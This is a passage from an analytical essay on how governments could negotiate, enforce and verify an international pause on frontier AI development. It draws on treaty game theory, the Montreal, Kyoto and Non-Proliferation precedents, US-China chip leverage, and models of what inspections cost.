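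Waiting could therefore leave more to share, but it could also make the balance of power less stable. If AI speeds up its own development, a few months of secret work could shift the odds more than a year does now. Governments also might not become frightened in time, since even the agent break-ins of 2026 didn't persuade Washington or Beijing to limit capability. Dickens adds that "as soon as possible" may mean human level anyway, because political agreement takes so long.

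Governments could try to get some of both advantages by agreeing on terms now and starting the pause when AI reaches a specified level of danger. While they were unsure which country would be ahead by then, each would have less reason to insist on terms that favour the leader. But the country that ended up ahead might want to withdraw, so an early agreement would help only if withdrawing would by then have serious consequences for that country.

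## Rewards and trade penalties that bring countries into a treaty

A lasting pause would have to include more countries than the leader and the follower. Dozens of other governments could host data centres, sell chips or eventually build frontier AI themselves, and each might hope to gain the safety of a pause without giving anything up. Economists have studied this free-riding mainly in environmental treaties, where governments have tried both paying countries to join and restricting trade with those that stay out.

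### Why only a few countries join

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce environmental treaties, so any country can stay out and any member can leave. A treaty therefore has to be internally stable, meaning no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these two conditions to a 1983 study of price cartels.

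Suppose each of ten countries can take an action that costs it 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, 1. A country acting alone would lose 2.5, so none does. Treaty members decide together, counting the benefits to every member. Three members would together gain 3 from each action, less than the 3.5 it costs, so they do nothing. Four members would gain 4, so all four act.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
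|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | none outside | 9 |

The four-member treaty is stable. If one member leaves, the other three stop acting and it loses its payoff of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 4. Larger treaties lose members. For example, a country that leaves a treaty of ten saves 3.5 and loses only 1. Under the four-member treaty, the ten countries get a total of 26, compared with 65 if they all cooperated.

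Changing the cost of acting doesn't help much. If acting costs 1.5, the stable treaty has only two members, although full cooperation would give each country 8.5. If it costs 9.5, all ten join, but each gains only 0.5. If it costs less than 1, every country acts without a treaty. Large treaties are therefore stable mostly where they achieve little, which economists call the paradox of cooperation. *International Environmental Agreements with Emission Abatement and Adaptation choices* (2022) finds the same pattern in a more general model, where large coalitions become stable once cutting pollution costs so little that countries could do as well on their own.

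Some theorists reviewed by Grabisch and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the whole treaty collapses if anyone leaves. A country that left would then get 0 instead of 9, so all ten would stay. But the other nine would each have to give up 5.5 to punish one country, and it's hard to believe they would.

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. As it predicts, few people joined a coalition that required members to do everything in their joint interest. Contrary to the theory, requiring less of members didn't attract more of them. Groups did much better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding. Governments might join an AI treaty more readily if it couldn't require more of them than they had offered, though the least worried government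 would then set the requirement for everyone.

### When one country can undo everyone's restraint

In Barrett's problem, each country's effort helps a little. With artificial superintelligence, the fear is that one unrestrained developer might cause the whole disaster, however careful the others are. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and a common example is a flood that comes in where the dyke is lowest.

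Suppose each country still loses 3.5 by holding back, but gains 10 from safety only if all ten hold back. Full membership gives each country 6.5, as before. A country that leaves gets 0 instead of 9, because it loses its own safety. Full membership is therefore stable without payments or penalties. The outcome where no country holds back is also stable, because restraint by one country achieves nothing. This is a stag hunt with ten players, and the main purpose of the treaty is to assure each country that the other nine will join.

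Countries with different interests are harder to bring into a treaty. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) describes the least interested party as the bottleneck, because the others gain nothing by doing more than it does. Suppose one of ten countries thinks the danger is slight and values safety at 1. Joining would cost it 2.5, so it refuses. The other nine then lose 58.5 between them, so they could easily afford to pay it 2.5 to join.

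The holdout can ask for much more than the 2.5 it would lose by joining unpaid, because the other nine countries get nothing without it. In Caparrós and Finus's payment scheme, each member gets what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of the treaty's surplus that depends on its bargaining power. If the surplus of 56 is shared equally, each country ends up with 5.6, so the nine pay 0.9 each and the holdout collects 8.1. Caparrós and Finus find that with payments like these, differences between countries can even help make full membership stable. But payments can't keep the holdout in if it expects more than 56 from going ahead alone, as a government might if it thought superintelligence was both safe and decisive. A worried country might also pretend to be unworried to collect a payment, like the bluffing owner in Myerson's example.

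AI is only partly a weakest-link problem, in which a single holdout can defeat a treaty. Most countries can't build frontier models, so their refusal wouldn't matter yet. A capable holdout may also depend on the countries that stop. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow somewhat too. That would give governments more time to bargain with a holdout, but an indefinite ban still wouldn't be safe unless the holdout joined.

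### What Montreal had and Kyoto lacked

Penalties on outsiders can overcome Barrett's problem. Caparrós and Finus explain that treaties tend to stay small when each new member benefits outsiders, and to grow when each new member hurts them, for example by putting tariffs on their goods. If each member's trade restrictions in the first example lowered every outsider's payoff by 0.5, an outsider facing four members would still do better to stay out, getting 2 instead of 1.5. With six members, it would get 3 outside and 3.5 inside, so it would join, and so would everyone else. A country that then left the full treaty would fall from 6.5 to 4.5.

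Rewards that only members receive can have the same effect. In the model in *Impact of social externalities on the formation of an international environmental agreement*, if no member would gain by leaving a treaty, the treaty grows until it includes every country. The hard part is getting past the critical size, which is one reason many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them.

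The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used both trade penalties and rewards to bring countries in. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members, and later imports of many products containing them. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund also paid their additional costs of switching to substitutes. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and every country in the United Nations eventually did too.

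The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries but did not restrict trade with non-members. A member that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but could avoid this by refusing a new target. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew. Kyoto still had about 190 members, but most of them had no emissions limits. Grabisch and colleagues cite a model that predicts this kind of treaty, which gains many members only by including countries that contribute little.

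A holdout can also use its position to win concessions, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol. The treaty could take effect only if industrial countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it, so once the United States had refused, Russia's ratification was essential. Before Russia ratified in 2004, it got more generous credit for its forests, and the European Union agreed to Russia's terms for joining the World Trade Organization.

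This comparison probably makes trade restrictions look more powerful than they are. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and soon had affordable substitutes, while replacing fossil fuels is far more expensive. Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, so members hardly ever had to use its trade restrictions, and we can't tell from this whether the threat of restrictions worked or was unnecessary. The evidence for payments is somewhat better, since China and India joined soon after the fund began.

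Only a few companies make the hardware essential to frontier AI, as was the case with ozone-depleting chemicals. But frontier AI has no substitute, and giving it up would be a large sacrifice for countries, as cutting greenhouse gas emissions is.

### The exchange behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, offered countries a trade. The five that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them. The others would give up the option of building them and accept inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

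In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb were under American protection and risked losing it if they did. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it to abandon a weapons programme.

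The bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed in several ways. The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads, so many members without nuclear weapons think they kept their own side of the bargain and got little of what they were promised. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology let India buy it, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. This made the reward for membership less exclusive. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

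The reward can also bring a country closer to what the treaty forbids. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

An AI treaty modelled on this one would let the United States and China keep the most capable systems, under strict limits, while other countries gave up building their own in return for access. Smaller countries might accept, since few of them could reach the frontier anyway. But the treaty couldn't put China among the countries that give up building their own. *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accepts the principle of reciprocal limits but warns that the language of arms control could "entrench existing technological disparities". It adds that China won't give up its right to develop advanced technology.

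### Models, chips and market access

A treaty could offer its members access to advanced models, AI chips, or both. Model access is the better reward for compliance because the host can switch it off. Chips are harder to take back, and a country that received thousands of them would be better equipped for a breakout.

Small deliveries reduce this problem. Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, recommends limiting exports of Nvidia's H200 chips and using each shipment as leverage, much as Washington did with the Middle East, where it announced large sales and then released the chips slowly. He notes that Trump seemed to have approved sales to China without getting anything in return. For other countries, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) favours tiers of access to chips, with some used to make deals with governments that could side with either Washington or Beijing.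 A treaty could put its members in the top tier.

Reserving benefits for treaty members is open to a moral objection. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped to create it. If so, governments couldn't justify withholding an AI-designed medicine from people whose leaders refused to sign a treaty. Member governments could still share medicines with everyone and keep chips and the newest models for members.

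Certification would work more like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international body that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting common standards for overseeing AI. Certified countries would refuse to import goods that uncertified countries made with AI, and could refuse to sell them chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) includes this plan in its review of treaty proposals.

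Customs officers would struggle to tell which goods a company had made with AI. The Montreal Protocol's members had a similar problem with electronics cleaned with ozone-depleting chemicals, which left no trace in the product. They decided that restricting such goods wasn't feasible. Chips would be much easier to control at the border.

### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two countries share frontier AI. They think disarmament won't work for AI as it did for missiles. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up new medicines and economic growth. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up instantly by sharing its model.

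Each country would suspect the other of sharing an inferior model and keeping a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments jointly run the best laboratory in the world, perhaps by merging OpenAI and DeepSeek. The governments would give it the most computing power and the highest salaries. The laboratory would develop one base model and adapt it separately for each country. A model is of little use without chips to run it, so the two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally.

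If the laboratory worked, it would greatly reduce the advantage of winning, which makes restraint easier in Roussel and colleagues' model. But it wouldn't by itself slow AI development. It would have to stay ahead of every private developer to reassure both governments, so it could become another competitor, with funding from both governments.

Some of the treaties Scholefield and colleagues review avoid this by giving a joint laboratory a monopoly on training above a set amount of computation. One puts the threshold at 10²³ operations and another at 10²⁴. Both are well below 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union presumes a model poses systemic risk, so private companies would have to stop training many kinds of model they already sell.

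The equal division of computing power would be the hardest part to accept. Aqib Zakaria, a co-host of ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, estimated in October 2026 that the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips, while China had the equivalent of about one million in chips of its own design and could rent almost another million abroad. If both governments pooled their computing power and split it equally, the United States would give up nearly half of its own. If the partnership later broke down, China would keep what its researchers had learned.

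### Waiting for the countries that matter

A treaty can protect its first members by taking effect only once particular countries have joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had joined. An AI treaty could name the United States and China, so that neither would have to stop before the other was bound.

A clause requiring every named country to join is more believable when each country is essential. In Barrett's ten-country example, the tenth country could expect the other nine to drop the clause, since they would each still gain 5.5 by going ahead alone. In the weakest-link example, the nine would each lose 3.5 by going ahead alone, so they would wait for the tenth.

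If a treaty can't take effect until certain named countries ratify it, each of them has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, including India, Pakistan and North Korea, and still isn't in force. An AI treaty should therefore require ratification by as few named countries as possible. The suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment are strong candidates, but naming Taiwan would be awkward because Beijing doesn't recognise it as a country. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty might need similar wording.

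### Threatening to throttle China

By October 2026, after the agent break-ins and the company leaders' calls to slow down, Goldstein and Salib were also proposing a threat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026, written with Goldstein) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries.

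The proposal, known as trade throttling, can work only if China finds refusing worse than joining and the deal offers it something better than permanent inferiority. It therefore differs from export controls meant to preserve America's lead whatever China does. A threat gives China a reason to join only if the United States won't carry it out once China agrees.

Whether Washington would do so depends partly on what it restricts. In the earlier example of a leader and a follower, a race was worth 56 to the leader and 24 to the follower, out of 100, so both would have accepted a 60–40 split. Suppose Washington cuts off so many chips that the follower's chance of winning falls from 30% to 10%. A race is then worth 72 to the leader and 8 to the follower. The follower would now accept as little as 8, but the leader would want at least 72, so it would rather carry out the threat than accept 60–40.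 Beijing would therefore have good reason to doubt that agreeing would spare it from the chip cutoff.

Restricting ordinary trade can make a deal easier to reach, whereas restricting AI hardware mainly moves the terms in the leader's favour. If a trade penalty lowered the value of a race by 10 for the follower and 4 for the leader, without changing who was likely to win, racing would be worth 52 to the leader and 14 to the follower. Both would still accept the 60–40 split, and the gain to share from a deal would rise from 20 to 34.

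China can also retaliate through ordinary trade. Trump backed down from his 2025 trade war after what GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* calls massive and effective Chinese retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing can restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones. American data centres also rely on Chinese components. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes the result as a "two-way leverage contest". Retaliation makes a trade war worse for both sides, which gives them a reason to want a deal, but it also makes Washington less likely to carry out a threat of trade penalties.

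So far, Washington has not used its controls as Goldstein and Salib suggest. Its trade representative said in September that export controls involving national security were "off the table" in trade talks, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The November restrictions on renting American chips abroad came closer to that use, because Bessent had pressed for them for months and got them just before he left for AI talks in Shenzhen. But the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes them as a way to close loopholes and show resolve. The talks concerned safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency channel.

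The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* supports maximum pressure alongside limited talks, but expresses doubt that Beijing would make or keep serious AI safety commitments. If that doubt is right, pressure might lead China to sign a treaty without complying with it.

### Whether China would build its own supply

The main objection to throttling is that China could respond by making what the United States withholds. China has already begun doing this with chips. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. The Korea Times cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers will have nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21% in a year. Even when Washington allowed sales of the H200, few orders came. In an interview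 reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips.

Chinese chips can hold a large share of the home market and still be worse than American ones or in short supply. Phillips-Robins writes that the H200, released in 2024, was still about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip at the end of 2025, and that Huawei didn't expect to match it until late 2027. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind.

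The machines that make chips are much harder to replace. China still imports immersion lithography systems, which print circuits on silicon. ChinaTalk's October discussion puts China's purchases at about 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these systems. At that rate, China could approach or even match American AI chip production within a decade. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* discusses a projection that, if exports of chipmaking tools stopped now, China might make about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The projection comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank whose founders support such controls.

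So the objection is strong against withholding chips but weaker against withholding chipmaking machines. Withholding machines would work slowly, though, because China already owns hundreds of them. The full effect would come in the 2030s, too late for a treaty that governments want before AI becomes much more dangerous. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the think tank, argues that a gradual restriction is less likely to provoke retaliation over rare earths, but it would put less pressure on China now. The United States would also need the Dutch government's help.

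Even a threat that Washington never carries out gives China a reason to stockpile and develop substitutes. Washington's leverage is therefore greatest before China has had time to prepare, and a treaty that depended on it would become less secure every year.

### When pressure still leaves room for consent

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Some developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the Convention in 1969 instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A government that signs a treaty because of a trade penalty has therefore normally consented to it in law.

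A more useful test of whether a treaty will last is whether its members are better off than if nobody had proposed it. In the ten-country example with trade restrictions, every country gets 6.5 in the full treaty and 0 without one. The penalty only stops countries from benefiting from the others' efforts without contributing, and each country could reasonably vote for it in advance.

The unworried country in the weakest-link example, by contrast, is 2.5 worse off in the treaty than with no treaty at all. If the others threatened it with a penalty of 3 instead of paying it to join, its participation constraint would hold and it would join. It would have consented in the legal sense, but only to avoid the penalty, and it would have a reason to leave as soon as the penalty fell below 2.5.

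Whether a country has a real choice about joining also depends on the kind of penalty. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could keep making the ozone-depleting chemicals and selling them to other outsiders, and it could escape the trade restrictions by meeting the limits without joining. Refusing to sell AI chips to a country that won't join a pause is similar, because it withholds something that would help the country do what the treaty prohibits. Cutting off the country's food would leave its government no real choice but to sign.

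## What monitoring costs, and how long a pause can last

A country that joins a pause has to help pay for monitoring and let its rivals see things it would rather hide. More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it can also discourage countries from joining. A voluntary pause therefore needs a level of monitoring that deters cheating and that every member will accept. Such a level may not exist at the start, and it can disappear during a pause.

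### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why countries that would all save money by limiting their weapons seldom agree to do it. A country can prove that it isn't secretly cheating by giving its rival enough access, but they argue that the rival may then see too much. An agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating would probably be discovered, and secure enough that the inspecting country wouldn't do better by using what it learned to attack or to win an arms race.

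Suppose a country's rival has to inspect 60% of its military sites to deter cheating, but could plan a successful attack after seeing 40%. Then no level of access works, even though both countries would prefer a deal to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect inspections would expose a violation at once, so a cheater would do no better than if it had armed openly without a deal. This would hold even for a decisive weapon that the other side could respond to only slowly.

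Their clearest case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. He had good reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

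Other governments avoided the problem by limiting things they could watch from outside. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspections, since spies and newspapers could easily follow the construction of a battleship. Britain opposed inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had stockpiled. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself. American officials instead devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

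Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, so the cases don't show how often secrecy is the main obstacle. But the governments' documents show that they took secrecy into account. In a 1951 report, for example, the CIA weighed the risk of Soviet concealment against the risk of exposing American secrets.

For AI, the severity of this problem depends on what inspectors check. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be mild for a ban on superintelligence, because the largest training clusters are easy to distinguish from most civilian AI and countries could keep them separate from military computers. Their argument is convincing for counting chips, but less so for checking what the chips are doing. A lab's training methods are among the secrets a rival most wants, and an inspector who can confirm that a training run is harmless may also learn how it works.

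### What inspectors would check, and with what

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries could verify a limit on training. Inspectors would first locate the AI chips through declarations, site visits and factory records, and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. Each large data centre would keep a log of what its chips do. Inspectors would check parts of the log, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work, until too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a prohibited training run.

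Governments could start the physical inspections now, but most of the technical tools need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least mature. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) compares how intrusive some of the simpler tools are.

| Tool | How ready it is | What it gives away |
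|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Usable now | A lot, since inspectors enter the building |
| Video tours that an auditor directs remotely | Mostly established | Somewhat less |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers to estimate its location | Feasible, but not yet in use for this | Little beyond a rough location |
| Rerunning a sample of declared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
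| Tamper-resistant counters inside chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to become widespread | Little, if they work |

None of these tools helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail. Data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, have unusual cooling equipment that satellites can reliably spot. A site a tenth that size has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel.

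Sales records and company documents help, but they leave gaps. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. As better algorithms reduce the computing power that dangerous training needs, inspectors will also have to find smaller sites.

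### The least monitoring that deters and the most that countries will pay for

Coe and Vaynman assume that the money spent on inspections is negligible next to the cost of an arms race. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan does the opposite, counting the resources that monitoring uses and leaving out the secrets it exposes. In Gan's model, a leader and a follower consider a 36-month pause. Each values survival at 1 and control of advanced AI at a further 4. They share control equally unless one breaks out and the other doesn't respond, in which case the one that broke out gets full control.

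The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. Each country's payoffs, before it pays for monitoring, are:

- **Cooperation:** 2.5 if both pause, which is 90% of 3, minus 0.2.
- **Breakout:** 3.2 if it advances and its rival doesn't respond, which is 80% of 5, minus 0.8.
- **Race:** 1.0 if both advance, which is 60% of 3, minus 0.8.
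- **Waiting:** 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances, which is 80% of 1, minus 0.2.

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. Let w be the response window, the number of months in which a discovery still comes early enough to matter. The chance that inspectors find nothing during the window is e^(−mw). A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if they find nothing. If they find the breakout in time, its rival resumes development and it gets 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if:

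2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

The cost of monitoring doesn't appear in this inequality because both countries pay it in advance, whether or not they cheat. Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and dividing by 2.2 gives e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms, mw has to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so the compliance constraint is that m has to be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032.

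The participation constraint puts a ceiling on m. Each unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and refusing the agreement leads to a race worth 1.0. A country therefore joins only if:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0

So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Deterrence needs an m of 0.032, which is lower, so an agreement is possible. Monitoring at that level lowers each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

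Monitoring at m = 0.032 would catch only 32% of breakouts in time. This is enough to deter, because a country that gets caught loses the whole difference between 3.2 and 1.0. But a government that miscalculated and broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even at the ceiling of 0.056, inspectors would catch only about half of breakouts in time. A country that insisted on a 90% chance of catching its rival would need m = 0.19, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

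### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability. It would need more than six months because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less left to learn as it gets closer.

Both countries keep building data centres during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research at a given level of capability goes twice as fast after a year. A breakout that starts later therefore takes less time to succeed, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed.

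| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed | What joining is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches the ceiling in month 18.9, when the window is 0.383 divided by 0.056, or 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but the monitoring would cost so much that both countries would be better off racing.

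If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months, and the agreement would hold until month 31.8. After that, the pause would end before a new breakout could succeed, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, but they have only 12 even on the first day, so no agreement would be possible. How long the agreement holds also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its own development. If that takes one month, the agreement holds until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9.

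In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A treaty that also froze each country's stock of AI chips would keep the window at 12 months or more, so the example agreement would be worth keeping throughout. But countries would give up more by joining such a treaty, because they also use those chips to serve customers. Gan also keeps the price of monitoring fixed. Better tools could lower it over time, but it could rise if sites become smaller and more numerous.

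### What the dates depend on

Gan describes the numbers as illustrative and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The dates are therefore not forecasts, and altering a few of the assumptions behind them changes the result completely.

In Gan's own simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It gets there in month 39.6, because it develops much faster once it restarts. This conflicts with the assumption that the follower wins if it overtakes the leader's frozen capability during the pause. How soon the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to disable the leader's data centres.

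The level of danger also matters, but more danger doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which is far more dangerous than the example. In simulations based on that scenario, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause about 2%. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking out. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the leader's threat to be believable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe from racing is only 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

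These results also depend on the follower wanting to break out. In the main example, a country that breaks out alone expects a 20% chance of catastrophe. If it expected more than 34%, an undetected breakout would be worth less to it than the payoff of 2.5 from cooperation. The game would then be a stag hunt, and monitoring would only have to reassure each country that the other is cooperating. Convincing governments that their own breakout is dangerous could therefore do more for a pause than improving inspections.

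### Rivals that are nearly equal

The closer the follower is to the leader in computing power, the less time the leader has to respond. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and varies how fast it could do research on its own, compared with the leader at the same capability:

| Follower's own research speed, as a share of the leader's | Response window at the start, in months | Agreement holds until |
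|---|---|---|
| 13% (main example) | 12.0 | month 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 | month 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 | month 2.5 |
| 100% (equal computing power) | 4.4 | never starts |

The main example looks optimistic for the United States and China. Its follower does research as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power, but Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports an estimate that China has about one-seventh as much as the United States. By Gan's square-root rule, one-seventh of the computing power gives 38% of the research speed, so the agreement would end between month 2.5 and month 8. National totals are only a rough guide to what a secret project could use, but an 18.9-month pause would probably need cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

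Deterring a follower with equal computing power takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. But at half the baseline cost, an agreement could at least start, because its 4.4-month window is longer than the 3.45 months needed.

If the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead immediately, so how long an agreement can last depends on how big a lead is decisive. If the decisive lead is worth six months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it is worth 12 months, the agreement holds until month 12.4, and if it is worth 18 months, until month 22.8.

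How long the agreement lasts also depends on how the countries would fare in a race. If the leader would end up with 55% of the control over AI after a race, rather than half, the follower gains less by cooperating and is more tempted to break out, so the agreement ends in month 10.8. At 60%, it ends in month 2.9. If the follower would end up with 55%, it is less tempted, and the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

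### Matching each other's safety research

Countries could make an agreement last longer by committing to the same amount of safety research and verifying it along with the pause. In Gan's simulation, this reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the example, lowering it to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting by comparison, and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

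The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%. That could easily happen, because inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from secret capability research. A commitment to do more safety research makes it easier for a cheater to hide capability research.

### Chips with built-in limits

Some researchers hope building limits into the chips would avoid much of this cost. They also hope it would make an agreement more stable by reducing what a country gains from defecting first. In one design that Ansari describes, a second processor sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, monitors everything going in and out, and counts the computation. In another, the chip contains thousands of tiny locks that let it run only while it has a valid licence.

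A simpler option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside. These chips could still be used to answer customers' questions, but they couldn't take part efficiently in a training run spread across a data centre.

In Gan's model, such chips could make monitoring cheaper, give earlier warning of cheating, and slow a breakout while the cheater worked to remove the limits. Like the missile-factory sensor, they might also confirm compliance without revealing much else, which would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. So the claim that they would stabilise an agreement is right in principle.

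Monitoring with on-chip counters depends on chips that don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take five and a half to eight years to come into widespread use, far longer than the pause in Gan's example. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one version of an add-on processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. But the processor wouldn't help monitor hidden chips, and its enclosure would have to resist tampering by a government that had the chip and plenty of time.

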